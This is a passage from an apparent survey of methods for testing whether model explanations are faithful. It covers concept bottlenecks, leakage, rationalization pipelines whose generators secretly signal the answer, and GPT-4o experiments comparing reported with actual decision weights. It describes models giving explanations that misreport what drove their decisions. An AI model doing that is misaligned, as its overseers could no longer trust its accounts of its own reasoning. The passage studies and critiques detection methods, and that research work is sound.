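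Similar methods now exist for agents, language models that carry out a task in many steps. *CausalFlow* (2026) takes a failed run, replaces one step with a correction proposed by a language model, and reruns everything after it. A step counts as responsible if any of several corrections makes the run succeed. This criterion can count too many steps as responsible, because a good late step can rescue a run from an early mistake, just as a better reranker can pass over a caption with a wrongly detected object. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) instead resamples the step from the same agent and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts, using Shapley estimates for steps that interact. Because resampling compares a step with what the agent usually does, it will not detect a mistake the agent makes every time.

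### Correcting concepts

A *concept bottleneck model* is a pipeline that passes on a list of human concepts instead of a text. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained such models to grade arthritis in knee x-rays and to identify birds. An encoder g predicts concepts such as bone spurs or wing colour from the image x, and a predictor f uses those concepts to make the decision, f(g(x)). The concepts are the explanation. As in other pipelines, a wrong concept is a reasoning fault if the bottleneck works as intended.

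Koh and colleagues replaced predicted concepts with true ones and reran f. In the x-ray task, correcting just two of the ten concepts reduced the root mean square error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. The decisions must have depended on those concepts, and the encoder's mistakes had been making the grades less accurate. For comparison, they trained a model with much more weight on the grade than on the concepts. Its concepts matched the human ones less well, and correcting them made its grades slightly worse.

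How much a correction helps also depends on what f was trained on. When Koh and colleagues trained f on true concepts, it beat the alternatives once they had corrected every concept, but did slightly worse than them with no corrections. When they trained f on the encoder's predictions, the reverse was true. The gain from a correction therefore reflects how well the encoder and f fit together, as well as the quality of the encoder.

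Correcting one component can raise average accuracy while making many right decisions wrong. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports an experiment that raised the scores of all concepts known to be present in an image. On bird photographs, accuracy rose from 76.46% to 83.16%. The change corrected 60.67% of the wrong decisions but made 9.92% of the right ones wrong, or roughly one new error for every two corrected. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, it made only 2.67% of the right decisions wrong.

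### Concepts that carry extra information

A concept score may contain information beyond the concept it is named for, which is called *leakage*. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) give an extreme example in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained an encoder to score handwritten digits on two concepts, "is 4" and "is 5", using a dataset that contained no fours or fives. A second network had to tell from the two scores whether each digit was odd or even. The true value of both concepts was always "no", so the second network's accuracy should have been 50%, but it reached 69%. The scores vary with how much a digit's shape differs from a four or a five, which gives clues about the digit's identity.

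If this model explained an answer by stating that the digit was neither a four nor a five, the explanation would be correct but would omit what drove the answer, which is an explanation fault. Leakage also makes the results of oracle substitution harder to interpret. Changing a score from 0.03 to exactly 0 barely corrects the concept, but it deletes the leaked information. If accuracy then falls, the drop reflects the loss of that information rather than how well the encoder recognises fours.

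*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and Bhatt, 2021) found that learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input, but its evidence came from attribution methods, which can be wrong too. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a more direct test, which shuffles the concept labels among the images and retrains a model. The shuffled labels carry no information about their images, so a model that decides by the meaning of its concepts should do no better than chance (10% with ten classes), and any higher accuracy is due to leakage.

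However, a low leakage score does not make the explanation faithful. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) scores leakage in four designs as how much more information a predicted concept gives about the label than the concept's true value does. A standard concept bottleneck scored 0.0523, while ECBM scored only 0.0017 because it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is benign and even necessary, because a list of concepts rarely covers everything a task requires. With only 22 bird concepts, a model without leakage identified 47.61% of the birds, while a leaky model with 500 additional unlabelled values identified 73.31%. Both predicted the concepts about equally well. The leaky model still responded properly to corrections because its training loss rewarded accurate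 decisions after every concept had been replaced with its true value.

This is a strong case for building such models, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to know why a model made a decision. The concept list does not include the information behind those additional 26 points. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the explanations are partial but considers them useful. They can help a user correct the model, but the user cannot rule out from them that an unlisted feature determined the decision.

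Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, prove that a correction to a model's concepts can do arbitrarily large harm even when the model comes arbitrarily close to meeting Espinosa Zarlenga's conditions for benign leakage. They also trained models on 80 sets of 50 bird concepts and corrected the concepts one at a time, in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's training loss, correcting all 50 concepts helped slightly on average, but in 91.2% of the orders the average loss was at some stage higher than before any correction. A new penalty on harmful steps reduced this to 51.4%. The harm was usually small, but it matters for attributing blame because users seldom check every concept.

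Verghese and colleagues suggest that the predictor learns to rely on particular combinations of concepts and unlabelled values, including the encoder's usual errors. Correcting one concept can create a combination that never occurred in training, much as the corrected word list did in the teddy bear case. But correction does not always do harm. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), where training penalises extra information, average accuracy rose with every group of concepts corrected.

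### Right decisions from wrong concepts

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) describes a self-driving car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network predicts these concepts from the camera image, and a fixed logical rule makes the decision. If the training data show only when to stop, the network may learn to activate "red light" for pedestrians as well. The car will then stop whenever it should, but when it stops for a pedestrian it will give a red light as the reason. Marconato and colleagues call this a *reasoning shortcut*.

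Oracle substitution misses this error if the experimenter looks only at the decision. With the correct concepts, "pedestrian" and no "red light", the rule still tells the car to stop, so the decision doesn't improve and the concept network isn't blamed. Likewise, if a pipeline answers the *Persona* question from a rationale that names Sjöström, replacing him with Bergman leaves the answer at "Sweden". The car's error would become visible under a different rule, such as one that lets the car pass a red light in an emergency as long as no pedestrian is on the road. A car that registers pedestrians as red lights would then drive on.

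Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, studied models that learn the rule as well as the concepts. The task was to tell whether the sum of two handwritten digits is odd or even. One model had an F1 score (where 1 is perfect) of 0.99 on the answers but only 0.07 on the digits. When the researchers fed the true digits to its learned rule, the score on the answers was 0.50, about what guessing would give.

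This happens because both parts are wrong and their errors cancel out. The network had merged many of the digits into the same few categories, and the rule had adapted to those categories. The result therefore doesn't mean that the model's own concepts are far better than the correct ones. Networks trained together to select words and to predict from them can similarly develop a code that only they share. The experiment shows that the two parts depend on each other's errors, so neither is solely to blame.

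The interaction in the invented example actually occurs in another of their experiments. They left out of the training data all pairs in which an even digit comes before an odd one. A model can then succeed in training by coding odd digits as 1 and even digits as 0, and subtracting the second code from the first. On the missing pairs this gives −1, which never came up in training. The researchers tried to prevent such solutions by giving the model the true digits, examples of the correct rule, or both, and tested it on the missing pairs.

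| Help during training | F1 score on the missing pairs |
|---|---|
| None | 0.01 |
| Examples of the rule | 0.01 |
| True digits | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.97 |

Examples of the rule gave no improvement on their own, but they gave an improvement of 0.57 once the model also had the true digits. An engineer who tried one repair at a time would have wrongly concluded that the rule was fine.

### The need for a real boundary

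Nushi and colleagues' method requires that components have clearly defined inputs and outputs and that people can interpret them. A concept bottleneck seems to meet both conditions because it has a layer with one labelled value for each concept, but *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that training a value to predict a concept only ensures that the value contains information about that concept, and does not keep other information out.

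One remedy for leakage is to round each concept's value to yes or no before passing it on. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, models that did this started with far lower accuracy than the leakage-penalised models and improved more slowly when users corrected only a few concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues found that rounding does not fully stop leakage, because even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can reveal a surprising amount about an image.

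The boundary also disappears if the decision can bypass the concepts. Koh and colleagues consider a network that predicts concepts and label side by side from the same image. Correcting a concept in such a network doesn't change the label, however bad the concept was. If the predictor uses both the concepts and the image, a correction may have some effect, but after a user changes "red wing" to "no red wing", the predictor can still detect the red wing in the image. So a decision that stays the same after a correction may still have depended on the concept.

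Joint language models have no intermediate output of this kind between the computation and the decision. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested whether these models' labels and rationales are associated, without replacing either. A probe might find a concept in the hidden states, but Koh and colleagues point out that the experimenter still would not know how to change only that concept.

A network can be trained to have a usable boundary. Espinosa Zarlenga took an ordinary image classifier and overwrote 22 of its neurons with true concept values during training, without training those neurons to predict the concepts. Afterwards, overwriting the neurons improved the classifier's decisions, and their own values tracked the concepts fairly well. But this training produces a new network with its own way of reaching decisions, so correcting it may not show which part of the original network was at fault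 for an odd explanation.

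## Experiments in which the fault or the true reason is planted

An experimenter can plant a fault in a system, or train a model to decide for a chosen reason and then ask the model for its reason. In both cases the experimenter knows the right verdict before the test begins, and so can measure how often a method detects a fault that is really there. Ordinary outputs do not allow this measurement. These experiments do not show how common the fault is in other systems.

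### A generator that signals the answer

Many of these experiments use *selective rationalization*, a kind of pipeline that Lei and colleagues introduced in 2016. A generator reads the whole text and marks each word 1 or 0. A predictor receives only the words marked 1, which form the rationale, and makes the decision from them. Nobody tells the generator which words to choose. The two networks train together to minimise

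prediction error + λ₁ × |share of words selected − target share| + λ₂ × number of switches between selected and unselected words.

The first penalty keeps the rationale close to a set length, and the second keeps the selected words together.

As in other pipelines, the guarantee of faithfulness covers only the component that makes the decision, here the predictor. The generator reads the whole text, so its choice of words can convey information that the words themselves don't contain. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) gives a toy example in which the generator selects the first word of every negative text and the last word of every positive one. The predictor then only has to check which word it received. Every decision would be right, but the one-word rationales would explain nothing. A generator could also select a full stop for one class and a comma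 for the other. This failure is usually called *degeneration*.

*FR* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022), short for "folded rationalization", gives a real example. A beer reviewer complains about the smell ("stale cereal grains dominate"), and the model correctly classifies the aroma review as negative, but its entire rationale is a hyphen. Liu, Wang and colleagues suggest that early in training, when the generator's choices are almost random, it may happen to select hyphens more often from negative reviews. The predictor then learns that a hyphen means "negative", and from then on training rewards the generator for selecting hyphens from negative reviews.

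The predictor based its output on the hyphen, so the rationale is faithful to the predictor but not to the whole system. If the generator selects hyphens only from negative reviews, it must first have identified the review as negative from other words. Those words drove the decision, but the rationale omits them. The generator may have interpreted the review correctly, in which case the system has an explanation fault but no reasoning fault.

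### Pretraining one module badly

Liu, Wang and colleagues planted this failure. They used beer reviews with separate ratings for appearance, aroma and palate, in which people had marked the words relevant to each rating. They first taught the generator to include the first word of a review for one class and leave it out for the other, stopping once this signal matched the true class in a set share of reviews, from 60% to 75%. Then they added an untrained predictor and trained the two together as usual. They called this a *skewed generator*.

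The table gives their results for palate. The F1 score measures how well the selected words overlap with the words people marked, where 100 is a perfect match. The system with a shared encoder is their proposed remedy.

| Accuracy required of the planted signal | Standard system: accuracy | Standard system: F1 | Shared encoder: accuracy | Shared encoder: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No planted signal | 90.0% | 65.5 | 89.7% | 67.0 |
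| 60% | 87.2% | 43.9 | 84.0% | 59.6 |
| 65% | 83.9% | 42.7 | 81.5% | 63.4 |
| 70% | 84.1% | 10.8 | 88.3% | 58.1 |
| 75% | 87.6% | 8.8 | 84.8% | 51.0 |

As the skew increases, the standard system's rationales lose almost all overlap with the human ones, but its accuracy starts and ends near 87%. An engineer who monitored only accuracy would not notice the fault.

These accuracy figures are weaker evidence than they look. The annotated palate reviews, which appear to be the test set, include 785 positive reviews and only 20 negative ones, so a model that always answered "positive" would score 97.5%. The same paper's hotel reviews provide a better example because the two classes are almost equal in number. With three-layer networks and no planted fault, the standard and shared-encoder systems both predicted cleanliness with 97.0% accuracy, but the standard system had a rationale F1 of 9.4 and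 the shared-encoder system had one of 38.3.

A low F1 does not by itself show that a rationale is unfaithful, because F1 measures only agreement with the words people chose. The researchers can blame the explanation because they planted the fault, so they know that the generator started out by signalling the class with a word's position.

The paper also reports an experiment, designed by Yu and colleagues in 2021, that plants the fault in the predictor instead. The researchers first train the predictor on only the opening sentence of each review, which is usually about the beer's appearance. They then train it together with a new generator to judge aroma or palate. After 10 passes through the data in the first stage, the standard system judged aroma with 82.6% accuracy and an F1 of 61.5. After 20 passes, accuracy fell to 76.8% and F1 to 11.0. For palate, accuracy after 20 passes was 75.6%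 and F1 was 0.6.

This *skewed predictor* has a reasoning fault, since it predicts a beer's smell from its appearance. If the generator adapts by selecting words about appearance, the rationale will be faithful to that bad reason. The two experiments are hard to tell apart by F1 alone, because both end with rationales that no person would have chosen. But accuracy falls with the skewed predictor and holds up with the skewed generator. This resembles the earlier invented example, where a correct decision was a reason to suspect the explanation.

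But accuracy would not always reveal the reasoning fault. Reviewers who like how a beer looks often like how it smells too, so on ordinary reviews, a predictor that judged smell by appearance might have been right most of the time. The researchers used reviews chosen to weaken that correlation.

### Remedies for signalling

Yu, Chang and colleagues add a third network, the *complement predictor*, which learns to predict the class from the words the generator left out. Training penalizes the generator unless this network does worse than the main predictor by a set margin. If the rationale is only a full stop, all the clues are in the leftover words, so the complement predictor does well and the penalty applies. One reviewer called a beer cloudy, "pretty gross" and "like swamp water". For this review, one version of the system selected ". looks", "no" and "no" without the complement predictor,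 and "cloudy", "lots", "pretty gross" and "no lacing" with it.

The same idea can help with diagnosis. If a classifier can reach the decision from the text that an explanation omits, the explanation may leave out the real reason. This can also happen when the explanation is faithful, because a reviewer who repeats a complaint five times leaves clues outside any short rationale.

In *FR*, the generator and the predictor share an encoder, the part of a network that turns words into vectors, and differ only in their final layers. Liu, Wang and colleagues prove that, if training reaches its optimum, the predictor must give the same output for any two rationales made up of uninformative words, so it could not treat a comma and a full stop differently. Real training does not reach that optimum, but sharing the encoder still worked fairly well on the palate reviews, where increasing the skew lowered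 F1 only from 59.6 to 51.0.

The shared encoder worked much less well on social media posts. Ruggeri and Signorelli (2024), in *Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning*, repeated the skewed-generator experiment on posts that annotators had labelled as hateful or offensive, or as neither. They avoided the beer and hotel reviews because they had found overlap between the training and test sets, small test sets, and only one person's annotations per review. On the posts, planting the signal cut the shared-encoder system's rationale F1 from 31.2 to 7.2, while its classification F1 fell only from 72.1 to 71.0. The classification score averages over the classes, so the objection about unbalanced reviews applies less to it. On an artificial dataset of random letter strings, the same planted signal did not harm the shared encoder.

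Ruggeri and Signorelli propose training the two modules separately. They start with a population of generators, freeze each one and train a new predictor for it. They then keep and recombine the generators that give accurate decisions from short rationales. On the posts, this method had a rationale F1 of 42.8 with planting and 42.6 without. The comparison favours their method because only one generator in its starting population had the planted signal, while every competing system started from a skewed generator.

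It is also unclear whether separate training prevents signalling, because a new predictor can learn a frozen generator's code as easily as an old one can. The method learned to select no words from posts that were neither hateful nor offensive. Ruggeri and Signorelli count this as useful flexibility, but it means that a predictor could classify a post by whether any words were selected, regardless of what they meant.

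### The same failure without planting

Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, argue that the fault arises even in clean data, where punctuation has nothing to do with the class. They had a generator pick out an essentially random 10% of each beer review and trained a predictor on the snippets. This predictor reached about 95% accuracy on the training data. A predictor trained on full reviews reached only about 58% on the same snippets, so the snippets contained little real sentiment. They conclude that the first predictor had learned meaningless patterns. That is plausible, but memorising the training snippets would have produced similar figures, and the high accuracy did not carry over well to new reviews.

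Their second experiment tests the predictor more directly. They trained an attacker, a network that selects words from a review to make the predictor choose the wrong class. If the predictor treats a full stop as a sign of a positive review, the attacker can select a full stop from a negative one. The attacks had a high success rate against the standard system. The researchers then trained the predictor to favour neither class when given the attacker's selections, and the success rate fell to around 50%, the same as guessing.

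Unlike overlap with human annotations, this test measures what the predictor responds to. However, a successful attack proves a fault only if the attacker's words are meaningless. A negative review may contain some sincere praise, and a predictor that classifies that praise as positive is working properly.

### Language models trained on a known rule

A language model that answers and explains with the same weights has no separate generator to skew, but researchers can still plant the reason for its decisions. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, did this with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two models from OpenAI. They invented 100 characters, each with one kind of choice to make. "Macbeth" chose between condos and "Thor" between refrigerators. The options in each kind of choice differed on five attributes, such as a condo's floor area and ceiling height. For each character,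 the researchers drew five random weights between −100 and 100. The character always preferred the option with the higher score,

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ + w₅a₅,

where a₁ to a₅ are the option's attribute values, put on a common scale, and w₁ to w₅ are the character's weights.

They then trained the models on 50 choices by each character. The examples showed which option the character chose but not the weights. Afterwards, the models made 50 new choices for each character, and the researchers used these to estimate the weights the models were actually using. In separate conversations, they asked the models to imagine making such a choice and to report how heavily they were weighing each attribute, without giving a decision.

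Each attribute then has a target weight, an actual weight and a reported weight. If the actual weight differs from the target, the model failed to learn the rule, which is a reasoning fault by the standard of that rule. If the reported weight differs from the actual one, the model misreported what it was doing, which is an explanation fault. The invented figures below show the possibilities for "Macbeth" and ceiling height.

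| Target | Actual | Reported | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| −60 | −60 | −60 | No fault |
| −60 | −60 | +40 | Explanation fault |
| −60 | +40 | +40 | Reasoning fault, faithfully reported |
| −60 | +40 | −60 | Both faults |

In the last row, the report matches the rule the model was supposed to learn, so comparing only those two would reveal no fault. The same comparison would make the third row look like a bad explanation, although the explanation is the part that worked.

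Plunkett and colleagues compared the weights across all characters and attributes, with these correlations:

| Comparison | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Actual weights with target weights | .84 | .87 |
| Reported weights with actual weights | .54 | .50 |
| Original model's reports with the trained model's actual weights | .10 | −.01 |
| Reported with actual, after training in reporting | .74 | .75 |

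Both models learned the rules well but reported them less well, so most of the error was in the reports. The third row is a control showing the original models, which had never seen the characters' choices and could only guess at the weights. Their guesses were almost useless, so the trained models' accuracy did not come from common sense about what people look for in a condo. The trained models also could not have inferred the weights by reading back their own choices, because they made choices and reported weights in separate conversations.

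The correlations probably understate how accurate the reports are. The "actual" weights are estimates from 50 choices per character, and errors in these estimates lower the correlation even if a report is perfect. If GPT-4o had learned every rule exactly, the .84 in the first row would fall short of 1 only because of estimation error, and a perfect report could not have scored above .84 either. The .74 after training in reporting would then be close to the maximum. However, correlation ignores scale, so a model that reported every weight at half its true size would score just as high.

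To train the models' reporting, the researchers showed them correct reports for 50 of the characters and tested them on the other 50, then swapped the halves. The improvement also extended to choices nobody had trained the models to make. The researchers asked for decisions on behalf of 100 new characters, such as which of two cereals Jean Valjean would prefer, and estimated the weights the models used without any planted rule. The correlation between reported and actual weights rose from .46 to .71 in GPT-4o and from .40 to .70 in GPT-4o-mini.

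### Rival readings of accurate reports

Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that the models may not be introspecting. Training on Macbeth's choices could have separately taught them to choose in a certain way and to give matching descriptions of Macbeth's tastes. The reports would then be accurate without drawing on the process that makes the choices, as in the causal bypass that Tang and colleagues found.

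The training in reporting leaves this question open, because its "correct" reports gave the target weights and not the weights that the models actually used. The researchers did this because a model that departs from its target may be falling back on common sense, such as a general liking for large condos, and they did not want to teach the models merely to report such habits. But the training therefore rewarded a model for stating the rule it was taught, even where it was following a different one. The most informative cases would be those in which the target and actual weights are far apart. If the reports follow the actual weights there, the models have some information about their own decisions, whereas reports that follow the targets only repeat what the models were taught.

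The results for new characters count against the recitation theory, since the models had no lesson about Jean Valjean to recite. But when nobody has randomised the weights, common sense about cereal and about Jean Valjean could shape both the choice and the report, and the two would agree without the model having any access to its own decision process. The planted rules therefore exclude only guessing from common sense, and the unplanted ones exclude only recitation. Together, the two sets of results are better evidence of self-knowledge than either is alone, but a combination of guessing and recitation could still explain both.

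The reports also concern a model's general policy for weighing floor area when it chooses a condo for Macbeth. A model could describe that policy accurately and still misidentify what mattered in a single decision.

### Testing the tests with edited models

When measures of faithfulness disagree, nobody can tell which is right without knowing the real reason for the model's decision. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) plant the reason so that it is known. For a question such as "Is Rihanna a singer?", they make two versions of one model, giving one the false fact that Rihanna is a researcher and the other the false fact that she is a lawyer. Both should answer "No", but for different reasons. The explanation "No, she is a researcher" is therefore faithful to the first version and unfaithful to the second.

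A metric passes a pair of explanations if it scores the faithful one higher. Zaman and Srivastava call the share of pairs a metric passes its *causal diagnosticity*, with a tie counting as half a pass. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average.

The experiments used two mid-sized open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, on four tasks. The models checked facts, completed analogies between countries and cities, counted how many items in a list belonged to a category, and answered questions that need several steps. In the counting task, a model might have to say how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits. The correct answer is two. A version that has learned to class countertops as fruit and grapes as furniture would also answer two, but it would be counting the countertop instead of the grape.

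Four of the metrics alter the written explanation and measure how the model's confidence in its answer changes. They replace the text with dots ("filler tokens"), cut it short ("early answering"), insert a mistake, or paraphrase it. Another metric, CC-SHAP, compares the input words that contributed most to the answer with those that contributed most to the explanation. Simulatability measures whether the explanation helps another model predict the answer. Each cell below gives Qwen's score first, then Gemma's.

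| Metric | Fact-checking | Analogy | Counting | Several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens | 0.828 / 0.893 | 0.561 / 0.810 | 0.630 / 0.843 | 0.682 / 0.585 |
| Early answering | 0.756 / 0.838 | 0.534 / 0.859 | 0.566 / 0.724 | 0.468 / 0.435 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.534 / 0.427 | 0.590 / 0.639 | 0.614 / 0.579 | 0.542 / 0.402 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.556 / 0.525 | 0.535 / 0.430 | 0.425 / 0.385 | 0.448 / 0.525 |
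| CC-SHAP (reasoning before answer) | 0.559 / 0.598 | 0.318 / 0.939 | 0.539 / 0.506 | 0.442 / 0.488 |
| Simulatability | 0.501 / 0.507 | 0.501 / 0.501 | 0.499 / 0.500 | 0.502 / 0.512 |

Only filler tokens did significantly better than chance on every task with both models. Simulatability was at chance throughout, as expected, because both explanations in a pair support the same answer and so help another model equally.

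Even filler tokens may not detect faithfulness. The metric measures how much the model's confidence drops when dots replace the explanation. Two explanations of similar length are replaced by nearly the same dots, so the model's confidence with dots hardly differs between them, and the metric mostly compares how confident each explanation makes the model. An explanation that agrees with a fact in the prompt will leave the model more confident than one that contradicts it, whether or not the answer depends on the explanation. One of Zaman and Srivastava's variants replaces every explanation with the same short string of dots, which makes the confidence with dots identical for both explanations. This variant did better on three of the four tasks and about as well on the fourth.

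The advantage of filler tokens also depends on how the test is scored and on the size of the model. When Zaman and Srivastava measured only whether the answer changed, not how far confidence fell, Qwen's score on fact-checking dropped from 0.828 to 0.500. In larger versions of Qwen, scores rose on some tasks and fell on others. On analogies, the score fell from 0.934 in the smallest version to 0.218 in the largest.

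All these results use explanations that the researchers wrote to fit the planted facts. When Qwen wrote the explanations itself, filler tokens scored between 0.485 and 0.528 on the four tasks, and paraphrasing did best overall. This is partly because, on the analogy and counting tasks, Qwen's explanations often did not mention the planted fact, so the researchers could no longer be sure which explanation in a pair was faithful.

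Planting a fact can fail. If it works, the model should assign a higher probability to the explanation that matches the planted fact than to the other one. This held for nearly all fact-checking pairs but for fewer than half of the analogy pairs, probably because the planted facts contradicted what the models had learned about famous capitals. The high analogy scores for Gemma therefore mean little. Passing this check shows only that the model has taken in the fact, not that it used the fact to answer.

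This method cannot evaluate metrics that change the input and ask for a new explanation, because such metrics cannot score an explanation that someone else wrote in advance. Another common test plants a hint in the prompt and checks whether the explanation mentions it. However, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, also by Zaman and Srivastava, reports that many explanations that fail this test are faithful according to other metrics, including more than half in some models.

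### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

Of the planted faults, signalling by a generator has the best evidence of also occurring naturally. Nobody planted the hyphen in the beer review or the hotel rationales that had an F1 of 9.4 alongside 97.0% accuracy. But the planted signal is stronger and simpler than most natural ones are likely to be. Without planting, the standard system's palate rationales had an F1 of 65.5, so it may have signalled only occasionally or not at all. A remedy that removes a signal in the first word may not remove a subtler one, such as selecting slightly longer phrases from positive reviews.

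Plunkett and colleagues planted deliberately unnatural preferences. A random rule is as likely to favour low ceilings as high ones, so a faithful report is easy to tell from a sensible guess. Most real decisions have sensible reasons, so the two will often read the same. A weighted sum of five attributes is also unusually easy to put into words.

In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava put the false fact in the prompt, where the model can simply copy it into an explanation. But the reasons behind most of a model's decisions are in its weights, so Zaman and Srivastava repeated three of the tasks on Qwen with MEMIT, which writes new facts directly into the weights. Filler tokens now scored 0.498 on fact-checking, 0.768 on analogies and 0.496 on counting. The fact-checking result may be due to the edits, which took hold far less often than facts in the prompt had. This can't explain the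 counting result, because there the edits took hold more often than before and the score still fell from 0.630 to chance. Zaman and Srivastava found the difference between the two editing methods statistically significant only for fact-checking, so the counting result may be partly noise, but it casts doubt on using the metric for reasons that a model learned in ordinary training.

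## Testing whether decision and explanation depend on the same information

A joint model has no readable intermediate output for an experimenter to correct, so researchers have instead tested whether its decision and its explanation depend on the same information. This dependence is necessary for the explanation to be a faithful account of the decision, but an explanation that meets this condition may still be unfaithful.

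Elton raised this question about the lung-nodule networks. Their designers argued that the attribute scores explain the diagnosis because the branches join near the base of the network. But a shared base only makes it possible for the diagnosis to depend on an attribute such as lobulation. The networks also gave no weights to show how much each attribute counted toward the diagnosis.

Elton proposed measuring the relation at the last layer the branches share. The measure uses mutual information, which is the amount that knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Unlike ordinary correlation, it also captures relations that are not straight lines. With H for entropy, the uncertainty about a variable,

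MI(X, Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y).

(Elton's paper prints the right-hand side with its signs reversed, which would make the information negative.) If D is the diagnosis, A an attribute score and L₁, …, L_N the units of the shared layer, the relatedness of A to the diagnosis is

R(A) = MI(L₁, D) × MI(L₁, A) + … + MI(L_N, D) × MI(L_N, A).

An attribute gets a high score if the units that carry information about the diagnosis also carry information about the attribute.

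The proposal included no experiment. A toy example shows its main weakness. Suppose the shared layer has two units, one for the nodule's size and one for its lobulation. Each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and in the data they always agree. In one network, the diagnosis copies the size unit and the attribute score copies the lobulation unit. In another, both copy the lobulation unit. Every mutual information is 1 bit in both networks, so R is 2 in both, even though the diagnosis and the attribute score depend on the same unit only in the second. Switching the lobulation unit by hand would distinguish the networks, because only the second network's diagnosis would change.

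The score can also miss a real connection. If the two units vary independently and both branches output 1 exactly when the units differ, neither unit alone carries any information about either output. R is then 0, even though both branches use the shared layer in the same way.

Elton also suggested training a separate model to predict the diagnosis from the attribute scores alone. If that model does worse than the network, the network is probably using something the scores leave out. If it does equally well, the network may still have reached its diagnosis in another way.

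### Adding noise and masking words

Wiegreffe and colleagues ran two tests of this kind on joint text models. They used a 220-million-parameter version of T5. That is tiny by present standards, so the results are now mostly of historical interest, but later work still uses the idea behind the tests.

The first test, *robustness equivalence*, adds random noise to the vectors that represent the input words and compares how much the label and the rationale degrade. For the label, the researchers counted how many answers changed. For the rationale, they measured how much it helped a separate model find the correct answer. They considered the two outputs associated if both stayed stable or both degraded, and not strongly associated if only one degraded.

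On the hamburger question, the model answered "have fun" at every noise variance up to 15, and its explanation still fit, though the wording changed. At 20, it repeated pieces of the question and explained that "a hamburger is a hamburger". At 35, it produced mostly punctuation. Across the dataset, labels and rationales both held up through a variance of 15 and failed from 20. Wiegreffe and colleagues drew similar conclusions from two other datasets.

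But the noise enters through an encoder that both outputs need, so enough noise will ruin both, even if they share nothing after the encoder. In the *Persona* example, the shortcut model that makes up the director after answering would pass this test, because enough noise would prevent it from either answering the question or giving a fitting reason.

Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, show that adding noise can be an imprecise intervention. They had a small Gemma model judge whether statements were sensible. When they replaced a few words so that the correct judgement changed, the model switched its answer. When they added noise to those words instead, the model gave the two answers similar probabilities, as if it could no longer do the task.

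In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) also object to the loose similarity thresholds. On the hamburger question, the noise rose in steps of five, so a label that failed at 16 and a rationale that failed at 19 would have seemed to fail at the same noise level.

Failing the test would also be inconclusive, because a faithful explanation might degrade before the label does. The label is a choice among a few options and can stay the same despite a lot of damage, whereas the explanation has to get a dozen words right.

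The second test, *feature importance agreement*, is more specific. It uses gradients to rank the input words by their influence on the label or the rationale, then masks the top 10%, 20% or 30%. Wiegreffe and colleagues trained a new model on each masked dataset and compared it with one trained on data with random words masked. Masking the words that most influenced the rationale lowered label accuracy more than random masking did, but less than masking the words that most influenced the label. Masking the words that most influenced the label also harmed the rationales more than random masking did.

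But two unrelated readers of the hamburger question would also agree that "hamburger" and "friends" matter more than "while" and "are". A network that only answers and a separate network that only explains could therefore pass this test together. The retraining is also open to doubt because it shows which words a new model needs to learn the task, and the original model may have used different words for a particular answer. Wiegreffe and colleagues accept that both properties are necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

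Learning to explain does not make a model's decisions sound, either. In *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) trained six models with and without human rationales, then tested them on cases where superficial patterns, such as two sentences sharing many words, point to the wrong answer. Results varied by model and task, but learning to explain tended to help when training examples were scarce and to hurt when they were plentiful.

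### Single and double dissociation

It is more informative to find a *single dissociation*, in which an intervention changes one output but not the other. For instance, a small change to a lung scan might alter the lobulation score but not the diagnosis. The diagnosis may not use lobulation, or it may just be the less sensitive output, since it has only two values and the evidence can change a lot without switching it from one to the other.

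A *double dissociation* adds a second intervention that changes the diagnosis but leaves the attribute scores alone, so the results can't be explained by one output simply being more fragile than the other. If the scores stay exactly the same while the diagnosis changes, the diagnosis must depend on something the scores leave out. This doesn't follow if the scores change even slightly, because a small change can flip a diagnosis that is close to its threshold.

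Attacks on image classifiers provide examples in both directions. Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, changed explanations without changing decisions. Attacking a network of the kind Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola designed, they slightly altered a handwritten 9 so that its concept values came close to those of a 2, but the network still classified it as a 9. They also attacked PrototypeDL, a network that stores 15 prototypes (typical digits) and explains its decision by the image's distance to each. An unaltered 2 was closest to a prototype of a 2, at a distance of 0.23. After the attack, its nearest prototype was a 0, at 0.94, and the two prototypes of a 2 were at 1.12 and 1.29, but the network still labelled it a 2.

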